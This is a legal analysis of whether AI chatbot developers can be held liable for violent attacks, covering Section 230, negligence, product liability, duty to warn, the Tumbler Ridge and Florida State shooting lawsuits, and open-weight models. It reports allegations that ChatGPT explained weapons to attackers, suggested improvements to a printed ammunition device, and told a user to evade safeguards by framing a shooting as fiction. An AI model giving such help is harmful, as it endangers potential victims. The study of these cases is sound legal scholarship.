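Section 230 bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". It defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. If a man defames his neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue him but not Meta, because he is the content provider. If Meta helped to write the post, it would be a content provider too and would lose its protection.

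Section 230's protection is unusually strong because it doesn't depend on what the service knew. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit applied it to a company that had received complaints about false posts and allegedly left them up too long. If Section 230 covered a chatbot's answers, victims might be unable to sue over them even when the developer's staff had read an attack plan and left the user's account open.

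Section 230 doesn't limit federal criminal law, so it offers no defence to a federal charge of material support or of teaching someone to make a bomb. It does override conflicting state laws. OpenAI could therefore try to raise it against a Florida prosecution as well as in private suits.

Many courts decide whether a service helped to create content by asking whether it materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The test comes from a 2008 Ninth Circuit decision about Roommates.com, a site for finding flatmates. The site required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then matched them by their answers. The court held that the site had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory content. The site kept its protection for a comment box where users could write whatever they liked.

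### From *Force* to *Anderson*

Before chatbots became popular, the argument was mostly about recommendations. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their families sued Facebook under the Anti-Terrorism Act, alleging that its algorithms had brought Hamas's posts to people likely to support the group. The Second Circuit held that Section 230 barred the claims because arranging other people's content is part of publishing it. Chief Judge Katzmann dissented in part, reasoning that Facebook sent a message of its own when it suggested a friend or a group.

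The Supreme Court took up this disagreement in *Gonzalez v. Google*. ISIS gunmen had killed Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, in Paris in 2015, and her family argued that YouTube's recommendations of ISIS videos were Google's own conduct. Google replied that no large site can be useful without sorting what it publishes. At the oral argument in February 2023, Justice Gorsuch remarked that AI can now write poetry and polemics, which goes beyond selecting or digesting what others wrote, and suggested that Section 230 wouldn't protect such content. The Court left the Section 230 question undecided because, after *Taamneh*, the family's complaint seemed to state little if any valid claim.

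A remark at oral argument binds nobody, though lawyers often quote this one because it is the clearest hint any justice has given.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) changed the debate, although it wasn't about Section 230. Florida and Texas had restricted how large platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for a fuller analysis, but the majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts according to its own standards. Justice Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether that would still be true if a company told an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool decided which ones were hateful. Conway cited this opinion in *Garcia*, although it concerned moderating posts rather than writing answers.

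About eight weeks after *Moody*, the Third Circuit relied on it in ruling against TikTok in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok recommended a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. The court reasoned that if recommendations are a platform's own expression, they are not information from somebody else, so Section 230 doesn't cover them. The Fourth Circuit took a different approach in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). The daughter of a pastor killed in the 2015 Charleston church shooting alleged that Facebook's algorithm had radicalized the gunman, and the court held that Section 230 barred her claims.

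*Anderson* conflates whether a platform expresses itself by selecting content with whether it created that content. A newspaper expresses itself by choosing which readers' letters to print, but the readers still wrote them. Section 230 protects publishers, and choosing what to publish is part of publishing, so the Fourth Circuit's approach fits the statute better when the content is a video someone else made.

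Some plaintiffs avoid the issue by suing over how a platform works instead of what its users post. According to Claims Journal (2026), juries in California and New Mexico awarded more than $381 million in such cases, though appeals courts had not settled whether the approach is valid. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* reports a similar ruling about Instagram's design and its effects on children.

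The Ninth Circuit also weakened the defence on 10 August 2026. Meta had tried to appeal immediately after a judge refused to dismiss several claims under Section 230, but the court held in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026) that it did not yet have jurisdiction to hear the appeals. According to Techdirt, which strongly criticizes the decision, the court treated Section 230 as a defence to liability and not as a right to avoid being sued. A company that loses this argument early will now usually have to go through evidence-gathering, and perhaps a trial, before it can appeal. The ruling covers federal courts in California, where Google and OpenAI face several of the suits over violence.

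### Why a composed answer fits the statute poorly

Section 230 protects a developer from liability for a chatbot's answer only if someone else provided the information in it. A user who asks how to fix a faulty bomb supplies the question, but the harm comes from the answer. The people who wrote the model's training data produced millions of documents, but probably none of them wrote this answer. Even if they supplied part of it, the developer can also be a content provider, because Section 230 defines that term to include anyone responsible "in part" for creating or developing the information.

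Developers might argue that a model only "remixes" what other people wrote. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this defense should fail if a false claim didn't exist in any form before the chatbot made it. It also cites Volokh's observation that human writers rearrange words they have seen elsewhere, too. Their writing is still considered their own, so rearranging words isn't enough to make the result someone else's.

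The argument for protection is much stronger when a chatbot searches the web and repeats what it finds. Henderson suggests a developer could design a system to piece together other people's text, much as Google's search results show short extracts from websites. If a chatbot copied three sentences from a bomb manual and linked to it, the manual's writer would have supplied the dangerous information, and the chatbot would be acting like a search engine.

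Baran, Kim and Halberstadter argue that a platform offering generative tools to advertisers should keep its protection, because the content depends on what the advertiser enters and the tool works the same way whether or not his purpose is lawful. This argument works if the user supplies the unlawful part himself, for example by asking a chatbot to correct the spelling in a threat. It is weaker if he supplies only a purpose and the model supplies the means.

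| What the model does | Who supplied the harmful part | Strength of a Section 230 defence |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes a web page word for word | The page's author | Fairly strong |
| Corrects the spelling in a user's threat | The user | Fairly strong |
| Summarizes several pages | Their authors, unless the summary adds something | Uncertain |
| Writes an attack plan for the user's target | Mostly the model | Weak |

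According to Techdirt, a regional court in Munich treated Google's AI summaries of search results as Google's own content. The summaries had linked two publishers to scams, though none of the pages they cited made those connections. An American court could reach the same result by holding that Google had materially contributed to the false connections.

Operational help tends to fall in the last row of the table. A plan is useful to an attacker because it combines scattered facts and fits them to his target, and the model does the combining and fitting. A developer might keep its protection for a paragraph quoted in the plan, but the victims would sue over the rest.

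### Rulings on generative AI

Few courts have applied Section 230 to generative AI, and the main decisions concern social media companies. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) describes three from the federal court for northern California. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the judge held that a platform doesn't lose Section 230 protection by using AI to moderate posts. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), the court was willing to consider that Meta's tools might have contributed enough to advertisements to make Meta partly responsible for their content. It treated the size of that contribution as a question of fact.

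*Bouck* helps plaintiffs most, because it let claims proceed on the theory that generative tools can make a platform a "creator" of unlawful content. But Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that this was only a ruling on a motion to dismiss, which other courts needn't follow. If Meta can lose Section 230 protection by helping an advertiser with his own advertisement, a company whose chatbot writes an entire answer should have a weaker claim to that protection. In August, Crowell & Moring still called Section 230's application to newer generative products a question of first impression.

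Developers don't always raise the defence. Character.AI appears not to have relied on it in *Garcia*, and Google left it out of its motion to dismiss a defamation suit in Delaware. In that suit, Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's chatbots falsely told users he had committed sexual assault and other crimes. Google argued that Starbuck hadn't adequately alleged damages, publication to other people or actual malice. It assumed, for the purposes of the motion, that a chatbot's output can be defamatory. The judge refused to dismiss the case in July 2026 (Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

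Adams therefore didn't decide who the author was, but what she said about knowledge is relevant to the violence cases. To prove actual malice against a company, a plaintiff must eventually show that the people responsible for the publication knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Starbuck says he sent notices to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements he is suing over. Google objected that Starbuck hadn't shown that the notices reached the engineers responsible. Adams replied that the legal department might be among those responsible for policing the output, and that Starbuck could look for evidence.

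This was a generous ruling, because Delaware courts deciding whether to dismiss a complaint ask only whether the plaintiff could possibly succeed. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI after the parties had gathered evidence. ChatGPT had warned its user about errors, and no evidence showed that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this answer would probably be false. Both cases suggest that a complaint about a specific, repeated fault is much better evidence against a developer than general knowledge that models make mistakes.

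Volokh discusses Starbuck's case in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), which says that Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content. That position fits his view that the First Amendment protects much of the same content. Helping to create an answer strengthens a developer's claim to free speech rights in it, but makes it harder to argue under Section 230 that somebody else provided the answer.

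### Claiming an answer and disowning it

The two defences are hard to combine. To claim an answer as its own speech, a developer has to stress how its training shaped what the model wrote. A plaintiff can then quote that argument to show that the company was responsible "in part" for creating the answer. American procedure allows a defendant to argue inconsistent positions in the alternative, but a judge may find neither convincing.

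A platform that recommends other people's videos can consistently say that it chose them and that others made them. A chatbot developer cannot separate the two as easily, because the choices that might make an answer its speech also help determine what the answer says. The defendants in *Garcia* avoided this problem by relying on listeners' rights. Goldman compares their position to speaking in the passive voice: somebody created the words, and the user has a right to them. This left the defendants free to deny being publishers, but Goldman thinks they gave up some of their best First Amendment arguments.

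If a developer must choose between the First Amendment and Section 230, the First Amendment is usually the better defence. Section 230 probably wouldn't have protected an answer the model composed, so the developer loses little by giving it up.

Claiming authorship of a model's answers could weaken a developer's defense on the question of knowledge. Its main answer to a charge of aiding an attacker is that no employee knew what the model was telling him. A jury may question how a company can express itself in words that nobody there has read. Both claims can be true, because a company can set general policies for a model without knowing about any one conversation. But a developer that claims close control over what its model writes makes it easier for a plaintiff to argue that it should have prevented the harm.

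Henderson also sees a perverse incentive in Section 230. A developer's claim to protection weakens as it aligns a model more closely with its own preferences and the model repeats less of other people's text. In theory, a company could therefore improve its legal position by doing less to make its model safe. In practice the incentive is probably small, because even a model with little safety training composes most of its answers, so its developer would probably lose the defence anyway.

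Plaintiffs, by contrast, want the answer to be the developer's, so that Section 230 doesn't apply, but they don't want it to be speech. Garcia's lawyers told the court that the defendants "cannot have it both ways", but FIRE pointed out that her complaint repeatedly described the chatbot as communicating with users. The plaintiffs' positions are compatible only if a company can supply a person with words without speaking to them, which is close to what Salib argues.

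## Negligence, defective products and the duty to warn

Families suing OpenAI over shootings mostly rely on negligence and product liability rather than terrorism law. They don't have to prove that anyone at the company intended or knew about an attack, or that the attacker belonged to a designated terrorist group. A negligence claim requires proof of carelessness, which a strict product liability claim does not.

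These claims are difficult because the families must show that the company owed them a duty and that what it did or failed to do caused the deaths, even though someone else chose to kill.

### Duty, breach, causation and damage

A plaintiff in a negligence case has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty to take reasonable care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. If a builder leaves a trench unfenced on a dark street and a cyclist falls in and breaks her arm, she can easily prove all four.

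To decide whether a defendant breached a duty of care, American judges sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Leaving out the precaution is a breach if B < P × L. Suppose a developer could run a filter for $5 million a year, and every ten years the filter would prevent one attack that would do $100 million in harm. The expected saving is $10 million a year, so the developer should run it. In a real case nobody knows P, and B has to include the useful answers that the filter would block for innocent users.

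Duty is usually the harder element to establish when a third person does the harm. People must take care that their own actions don't injure others, but they usually have no duty to control someone else or to warn that person's victims. For example, someone who overhears a stranger planning a murder is generally not liable for doing nothing.

One exception covers people who have a special relationship with the dangerous person. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They told the campus police, who released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that when therapists determine, or should determine, that a patient seriously endangers someone else, they must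 take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Lior's *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026) counts 29 states that impose such a duty on therapists, 17 that allow them to give a warning, and four that do neither.

Another exception is negligent entrustment, which means supplying something dangerous to someone obviously unfit to have it. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a man who had been drinking heavily bought a rifle at a K-Mart and shot his former girlfriend, leaving her quadriplegic. Florida's Supreme Court held that a shop can be liable for selling a gun to a buyer it knows, or has reason to know, is drunk. The doctrine concerns physical things, so a court would have to extend it to cover a ChatGPT account, but the idea fits a company that keeps serving someone it has good reason to think is dangerous.

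A plaintiff who objects to the answers a chatbot gave is suing over the company's own conduct. But she needs an exception such as *Tarasoff* if she objects that the company told nobody about a user, because she is then asking the court to make the company responsible for controlling him.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the system flagged her for "gun violence activity and attack planning". They also allege that a safety team reviewed the account and recommended telling the police, but company leaders overruled the team and closed the account instead. OpenAI has said the conversations didn't meet its threshold for a report, which required evidence of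 an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself.

The parties dispute who made the decision in June. The families allege in their suits that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made it, and that the company was protecting its reputation. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. The families can quote his letter to a jury, but an apology doesn't establish that the company had a legal duty to alert the police.

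Relatives and victims filed seven suits in April, including one for a 12-year-old who had been shot. On 2 September, teachers, students and a principal who were at the school filed 30 more, bringing the total to 37 (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

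The province filed its own suit in California on 21 September over the failure to report her (Jamaica Observer, *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* (2026)). Like the families, it alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected their staff's advice (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026)). OpenAI is contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (paNOW, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)).

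OpenAI's motions to move the cases to Canada suggest how it would defend itself at trial. It says that police officers, mental-health providers, school officials and much of the evidence on causation are beyond the reach of a California court's subpoenas (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). OpenAI would presumably argue that other people knew more about Van Rootselaar and had better chances to stop her. In November it also asked for dismissal on free speech grounds, arguing that "conversations with AI" should have the same protection as books and video games (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

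Judge Corley doesn't appear to have ruled on any of these motions by 5 December, but on 3 December she ordered most of the chat logs unsealed. The Canadian Press reports that the conversations she kept sealed involve "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives or other weapons. She also said that a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental-health problems. The same report summarizes two *Mother Jones* articles, one of which relies on unnamed sources. According to those articles, ChatGPT praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had 3D-printed and suggested improvements. It also allegedly told her she could get around its safeguards by presenting a mass shooting as fiction.

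News coverage has concentrated on OpenAI's silence after it closed the account. But if ChatGPT helped her prepare, the families can also sue over the company's own product, and the rule that there is no duty to control other people would matter much less.

### The Florida State University suits

Tiru Chabba was one of the two men killed at the university. His widow, Vandana Joshi, sued several OpenAI companies and the gunman, Phoenix Ikner, in federal court in Tallahassee on 10 May 2026.

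Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI built a product that kept conversing about an attack, did not alert a human who could call the police, and came without adequate warnings to the public. It also accuses the company of playing down known risks to reach the market sooner. CyberScoop reports that the suit pleads negligence and calls ChatGPT's unsafe condition a "substantial factor" in the harm.

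According to the complaint, Ikner got a shotgun and a handgun from his stepmother and uploaded photographs of guns to ChatGPT, which identified them and explained how to use them. He reached a campus car park at about 11:00 and consulted ChatGPT there, then again beside the student union shortly before he opened fire at about noon. Joshi claims that ChatGPT either failed to recognize the danger in the messages taken together or was never designed to recognize it. She doesn't claim that an OpenAI employee read any of the messages.

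OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. According to Law360, the company argues that it could not have known Ikner's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. Joshi's opposition, filed in October, disputes OpenAI's free speech defence.

Elizabeth Mall and Madison Askins have also sued in the same court. Unlike Joshi's complaint, Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* and Askins' complaint name Altman as a defendant. A plaintiff who sues an executive personally usually has to show that the executive took part in the wrong, so these suits will probably depend more than Joshi's on what Altman decided about testing and release.

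Joshi has also sued Ikner, the gunman, but that may not reduce what OpenAI owes. In a 1997 case about a shooting in a Wal-Mart car park, Florida's Supreme Court held that a negligent business can't reduce its share of the damages by assigning part of the blame to a deliberate attacker. The legislature has since changed this rule for property owners. If the old rule still covers companies like OpenAI, OpenAI could owe all of the damages even if jurors found Ikner far more to blame.

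### Florida's consumer-protection suit

Florida's own civil suit avoids most questions about who caused the shooting. The state sued OpenAI and Altman in state court on 1 June, mainly under a statute against unfair and deceptive business practices (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Complaint*, 2026). It alleges OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable, especially to families, while knowing it could give dangerous advice. The state also asks the court to end what it calls a public nuisance.

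A practice is deceptive under this law if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer to her detriment. It can be unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. A company that "knew or should have known" its conduct was unfair or deceptive acts wilfully and can owe up to $10,000 per violation. The state says ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion, though a judge would be unlikely to award that much.

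Florida alleges in its complaint that ChatGPT "aided and abetted" mass shooters, but it can win without proving this, as can the eight states that sued in October. The statute fits the shooting itself less well, because the men who died were not OpenAI's customers and had not relied on its advertising.

In September the state went further and asked that OpenAI stop developing new models. That would be a drastic remedy for misleading advertising. It would leave the existing ChatGPT running and could delay a safer replacement.

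### Whether a chatbot's words are a product

A company that sells a defective product can be strictly liable to bystanders as well as buyers, so a shooting victim who never used ChatGPT could bring a claim. Design defects and failures to warn are the most relevant here.

In many states, a design is defective if the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative. As an alternative, Joshi's complaint proposes that ChatGPT refuse conversations that encourage harm "either alone or cumulatively" and send high-risk ones to human reviewers. Florida's Supreme Court prefers to ask whether a product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The state's collection of advertisements is therefore useful to the families too, because advertising a product as safe leads consumers to expect more safety.

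Failure to warn is a weaker claim in cases of violence. A warning label on a ladder works because the reader wants to avoid falling. Telling Ikner that ChatGPT might help him shoot people would have changed nothing, and neither would a general notice to Chabba, who was on campus for work. A warning to the police about Ikner might have saved Chabba, but whether there was a duty to give one is a question of negligence and *Tarasoff*.

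A court hearing a product liability claim must first decide whether there is a product. Product liability law developed around physical things such as cars and medicines. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a case about errors in a mushroom encyclopedia, the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product. But it accepted that aeronautical charts can be products, because a pilot uses a chart like a compass, and it suggested that software that fails to do its job might be one too.

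*James v. Meow Media* (2002) is closer on its facts. A 14-year-old killed three students at a Kentucky high school in 1997, and their parents sued companies that made video games, a film and websites he had used. The Sixth Circuit refused to treat the ideas and images in them as products. It also held that the companies owed no duty, because they could not have foreseen that one boy would react to a game by committing murder. The first holding is more useful to OpenAI than the second, because Ikner asked ChatGPT about school shootings, while a game's maker learns nothing about why someone is playing.

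George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes a journalist who called the *Garcia* ruling against Character.AI the "Big Tobacco moment" for AI. That seems premature, since Judge Conway only let the case go forward. A court could apply her distinction between defects in the app and the ideas in it by asking whether the plaintiff can describe the defect without quoting the conversation. A claim that OpenAI let a banned user open a new account passes this test, as does a claim that nothing alerted a human reviewer, but a claim that ChatGPT told the user when the building was busy fails it.

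The test is imperfect, because a system needs to alert a human reviewer only if a conversation is alarming, and showing that it was alarming requires looking at what was said. But the test lets a court treat the systems around a model as a product without deciding whether every sentence the model writes is also a product. Victims would still be free to sue in negligence over the sentences, subject to the First Amendment.

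### Whether the chatbot made a difference

OpenAI's argument that the information was widely available is strong against some claims and fails against others, because each claim requires a different comparison with what would have happened if the company had taken proper care.

| Complaint | What the plaintiff must show | Effect of the argument that the facts were a search away |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT answered practical questions | After a refusal, he would have given up or done less harm | Strong for simple facts, weaker for advice fitted to his plan |
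| ChatGPT encouraged him | Without its encouragement, he would not have attacked | Little, since a search engine doesn't offer companionship |
| OpenAI alerted nobody | After an alert, somebody would have stopped him | None |

In the Florida case, much depends on which of ChatGPT's answers is at issue. Joshi's complaint says that Ikner began the attack with the shotgun, after ChatGPT had explained how to load and operate it, but the shotgun didn't fire. He then got the handgun from his car and shot people with it. The last-minute advice about the shotgun therefore seems to have caused no injuries, so Joshi needs to rely on other answers, such as those about the handgun or about when and where to attack. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that, according to state authorities, ChatGPT gave information on the time and place that would produce the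 most victims. But Ikner was a student at FSU and probably already knew roughly when the building was busy.

Plaintiffs can reply that a chatbot, unlike a search engine, combines scattered facts and answers follow-up questions. Some attackers would have persisted without that help, but others would have made mistakes, lost their nerve or taken long enough for someone to notice. This argument is convincing for a complicated task such as building a bomb, but much less so for firing a handgun, which many people can do without instruction.

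Encouragement could matter more. Ikner had confided in ChatGPT for about a year, and a jury might believe that its attentive replies, without any objection, made murder seem more reasonable to him. But proving this would require evidence about his state of mind, and many lonely people confide in chatbots without hurting anyone.

The claim that OpenAI should have alerted police depends partly on timing. At Florida State, Ikner asked his most alarming questions on the day of the attack and sent his last message about three minutes before it. Even a perfect system would have had little time to alert a reviewer and for the reviewer to reach the campus police. At Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had eight months to make a report, but the families must show what the police would have done with one in June 2025. Officers might have visited the shooter's home, removed guns, or done nothing because she had committed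 no crime. OpenAI's point about Canadian witnesses is therefore relevant to the substance of the claim as well as to procedure.

Even if OpenAI's carelessness contributed to the killings, the company can argue that the killers' free choices broke the chain of causation. That defence usually fails if the defendant should have guarded against the kind of wrong the other person committed. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. California's Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station because reckless driving was the obvious danger of such a contest.

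OpenAI might cite *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), in which a driver using FaceTime, Apple's video-call app, hit another car and killed a five-year-old girl. Her family argued that Apple should have made the app lock when the phone was moving. A California appeals court dismissed the claim, holding that Apple owed no duty and that the driver's conduct was the real cause. Unlike the radio station in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), whose contest led listeners to race on public roads, Apple had only sold a phone that the driver misused.

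A developer whose chatbot answers innocent-looking questions is more like Apple, while one whose chatbot urges a man to attack is more like the radio station. If a developer carelessly ignores signs of a planned shooting, the shooting can hardly count as an unexpected interruption, because it is the reason for looking out for those signs. Pointing to the intervening crime is therefore a weak defence once a court has found a duty to guard against it.

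### Lior's case for a duty to protect

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues that courts should extend the idea behind *Tarasoff* to AI companies. Under Lior's proposal, a company with special knowledge that a user poses a serious danger to themselves or others would have to take reasonable steps, such as restricting the user's account or telling the authorities. Lior considers this simpler than product liability because a court would examine how people responded to a warning instead of looking for a defect inside a model.

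In some ways the duty would be easier for a developer than for a therapist, who has promised confidentiality. Lior argues that privacy norms are weaker online, and that this lowers the threshold for disclosure. The recent order in the Tumbler Ridge cases gives her some support. OpenAI had cited the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts disclosing users' electronic messages, but Corley held that the company had not shown the Act applies to ChatGPT. Still, disclosure can do users considerable harm even where the law protects them poorly. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes, and someone frightened by his own violent thoughts may stop talking about them if he expects a visit from the police.

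False alarms are the more serious difficulty, because real attackers are rare. Suppose that 100 of a service's 100 million users plan an attack in a given year, and that software catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users, or about 10,000 people. Fewer than one in 100 flagged users would be a real attacker, and a company that reported them all would overwhelm the police with reports about people who weren't planning attacks, such as novelists and angry teenagers.

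Suppose that trained reviewers read every flagged conversation, dismiss 99 percent of the false alarms and keep 90 percent of the real plans. The company would report about 81 attackers and 100 innocent people. Those are still many mistakes, but police regularly handle tips of this quality. Although the figures are invented, they suggest that a duty to report should begin after human review rather than with an automated flag.

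Lior would begin with a narrow duty of roughly this kind, and calls the Tumbler Ridge case relatively straightforward because people had reviewed the flagged content. *Gavalas v. Google*, which she also cites, is a weaker example. The system allegedly flagged Jonathan Gavalas's account 38 times in five weeks for "sensitive content", without restricting it. Repeated flags are a good reason for a person to review the account, but such a broad label is weak evidence of whether he would hurt anyone.

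Even therapists predict violence badly, and Lior accepts that a reviewer at a technology company is likely to be worse placed. A therapist questions the patient in person, often over months, while a reviewer sees only text and may not know the author's age or country. But the reviewer has the user's exact words, and a therapist works from memory and notes. The reviewer also only has to recognize that the police should take a look, not predict the attack accurately, and the police can find out things that the reviewer can't.

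It may also be unclear whom to protect. Poddar had a particular victim in mind, but a user who talks about shooting strangers may not. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood, and he killed a five-year-old within a day. California's Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn, since nobody could have identified the victim in advance. A plan to attack a particular school falls between the two cases, because the company could contact the school without knowing which students were in danger.

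A broad duty could also encourage companies to stop monitoring so that they never learn anything they would have to report. Lior expects courts to reject such wilful blindness. Negligence law addresses the problem more directly, because failing to monitor can itself be negligent. But this applies only if the company already owes a duty of care, and it encourages companies to read more private conversations. If courts required constant surveillance, the harm to ordinary users could easily exceed the benefit.

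On balance, a narrow duty to warn seems justified when trained staff have read a conversation and believe the user is planning serious violence. Reporting then puts little burden on the company, and the false alarms are few enough for the police to check. The argument is much weaker for conversations nobody has read.

### The stranger and the flagged account

In the stranger case, the victims would have a better chance with a negligence claim than under any of the rules about helpers, but they would probably still lose. They could argue that answering the questions was the company's own conduct, so they don't need to show a special relationship. Florida would be a favourable place to sue because its Supreme Court held in 1992 that anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk owes a duty to the people in it. Breach would be harder to prove than duty. If each question and the conversation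 as a whole looked ordinary, a careful developer would have answered them too, and the attacker could probably have found the answers elsewhere.

The result could change if each question looked ordinary but the combination did not, as Joshi claims. A pattern that nobody noticed is of little use to a prosecutor, but a civil jury may ask whether a careful company would have built a system to notice it. The state's complaint notes that since 2024 ChatGPT has had a memory feature, on by default, that lets it refer to past conversations. If it used Ikner's earlier messages to personalize its answers, jurors may wonder why OpenAI couldn't use them to recognize danger. They would also need evidence that such a system was feasible and would not have flagged thousands of harmless students.

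In the flagged-account case, the staff know about the plan, so foreseeability is easy to prove and the main dispute is over duty. The company would say that it stopped helping when it closed the account and had no more obligation to call the police than the man in the bar did. The victims could answer that the company took on the job of protecting the public when it began reviewing dangerous users, and then did that job badly. Courts do hold people liable for carelessly performing a task they volunteered for, but usually only if they made matters worse or others relied on them. Closing an account doesn't make a town more dangerous, and the residents didn't know that the company was reviewing users.

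The victims' better argument is therefore Lior's, which asks a court to extend *Tarasoff* beyond therapists. California's courts might do so, but Florida's seem less likely to. In 1991 a Florida appeals court refused to impose the duty even on a psychiatrist, although statutes now deal with threats that patients make to mental-health professionals. If a court did recognize the duty, the victims' chances would depend on how specific the user's plan was. If he had named a school and a date, the police could have acted on that information, and the company would have trouble explaining why it had not told them. If he had only described violent fantasies, a jury could reasonably decide that closing the account was enough.

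## Open-weight models and autonomous agents

A duty to warn about dangerous users only makes sense for a company that can see its users, and the developer of an open-weight model can't. Autonomous agents raise a different legal problem. These AI systems carry out tasks themselves, for example by browsing websites and buying things, so their developers may have supplied actions as well as words.

### The downloaded-model case

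In the downloaded-model case, a terrorist group retrains a published model and uses it offline. Section 2339B punishes anyone who knowingly provides material support "to" a foreign terrorist organization. Model weights fit the definition of support fairly easily, since it includes intangible property. It is less clear that the developer provided them to the group. The group has a copy of files that the developer made available, but if that were enough, a newspaper would also be providing its weather forecast to every terrorist who reads it. The plaintiffs in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* planned to teach members of two particular groups, whereas a developer that posts the same files for everyone and has no contact with the group is acting independently of it.

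Knowledge is also hard to establish. When it publishes the weights, the developer knows at most that some terrorists will probably download them. If it later learns that a group has done so, it has already provided them. In *Rosemond*, the Supreme Court required an accomplice to know of the crime while he could still withdraw from it, but a developer can't take back files that others have copied.

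Releasing a new version of the model is a harder case. A developer that has read credible reports that ISIS uses the current version can be practically certain that a designated group will take the better one. A prosecutor could call that knowing support. But the same reasoning would cover anyone who updates a free map or messaging app after learning that ISIS uses it, so a court would probably require some dealing between the developer and the group. If the developer's staff knew they were answering the group's technical questions or retraining the model for it, the fact that the weights were public would be no defence.

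Victims who sue for negligence or a defective product don't need to prove such dealings. However, manufacturers can often escape liability if someone substantially altered the product after it left their control. Some courts make an exception for alterations that the manufacturer should have foreseen, and developers know that people retrain open-weight models to remove their refusals. The victims' best argument would therefore be that a careful developer, before deciding to publish the model, would have tested what it could do after retraining.

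### Weights as speech

Developers might also argue that the First Amendment protects publishing weights, as it may protect publishing code. The main cases come from the 1990s, when the US government treated encryption software as a weapon, required a licence to export it, and counted posting it online as export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that his source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The opinion is not binding because the court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

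In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which still stands, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. Peter Junger, a law professor, had wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. Under the ruling, the government can still regulate what code does, subject to intermediate scrutiny.

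The comparison with source code works less well for weights, because a programmer can read source code and see how a method works, but even an expert can learn little from reading billions of numbers. Researchers exchange weights and study them by experiment, so developers can reasonably argue that publishing them communicates something. In 2001 the Second Circuit extended First Amendment protection to object code, the form of a program that machines run, but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. If courts treat weights the same way, the First Amendment would probably stop the government from requiring a licence for every release, but courts could still uphold a narrow rule for models with exceptionally dangerous abilities.

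### The Tornado Cash prosecution

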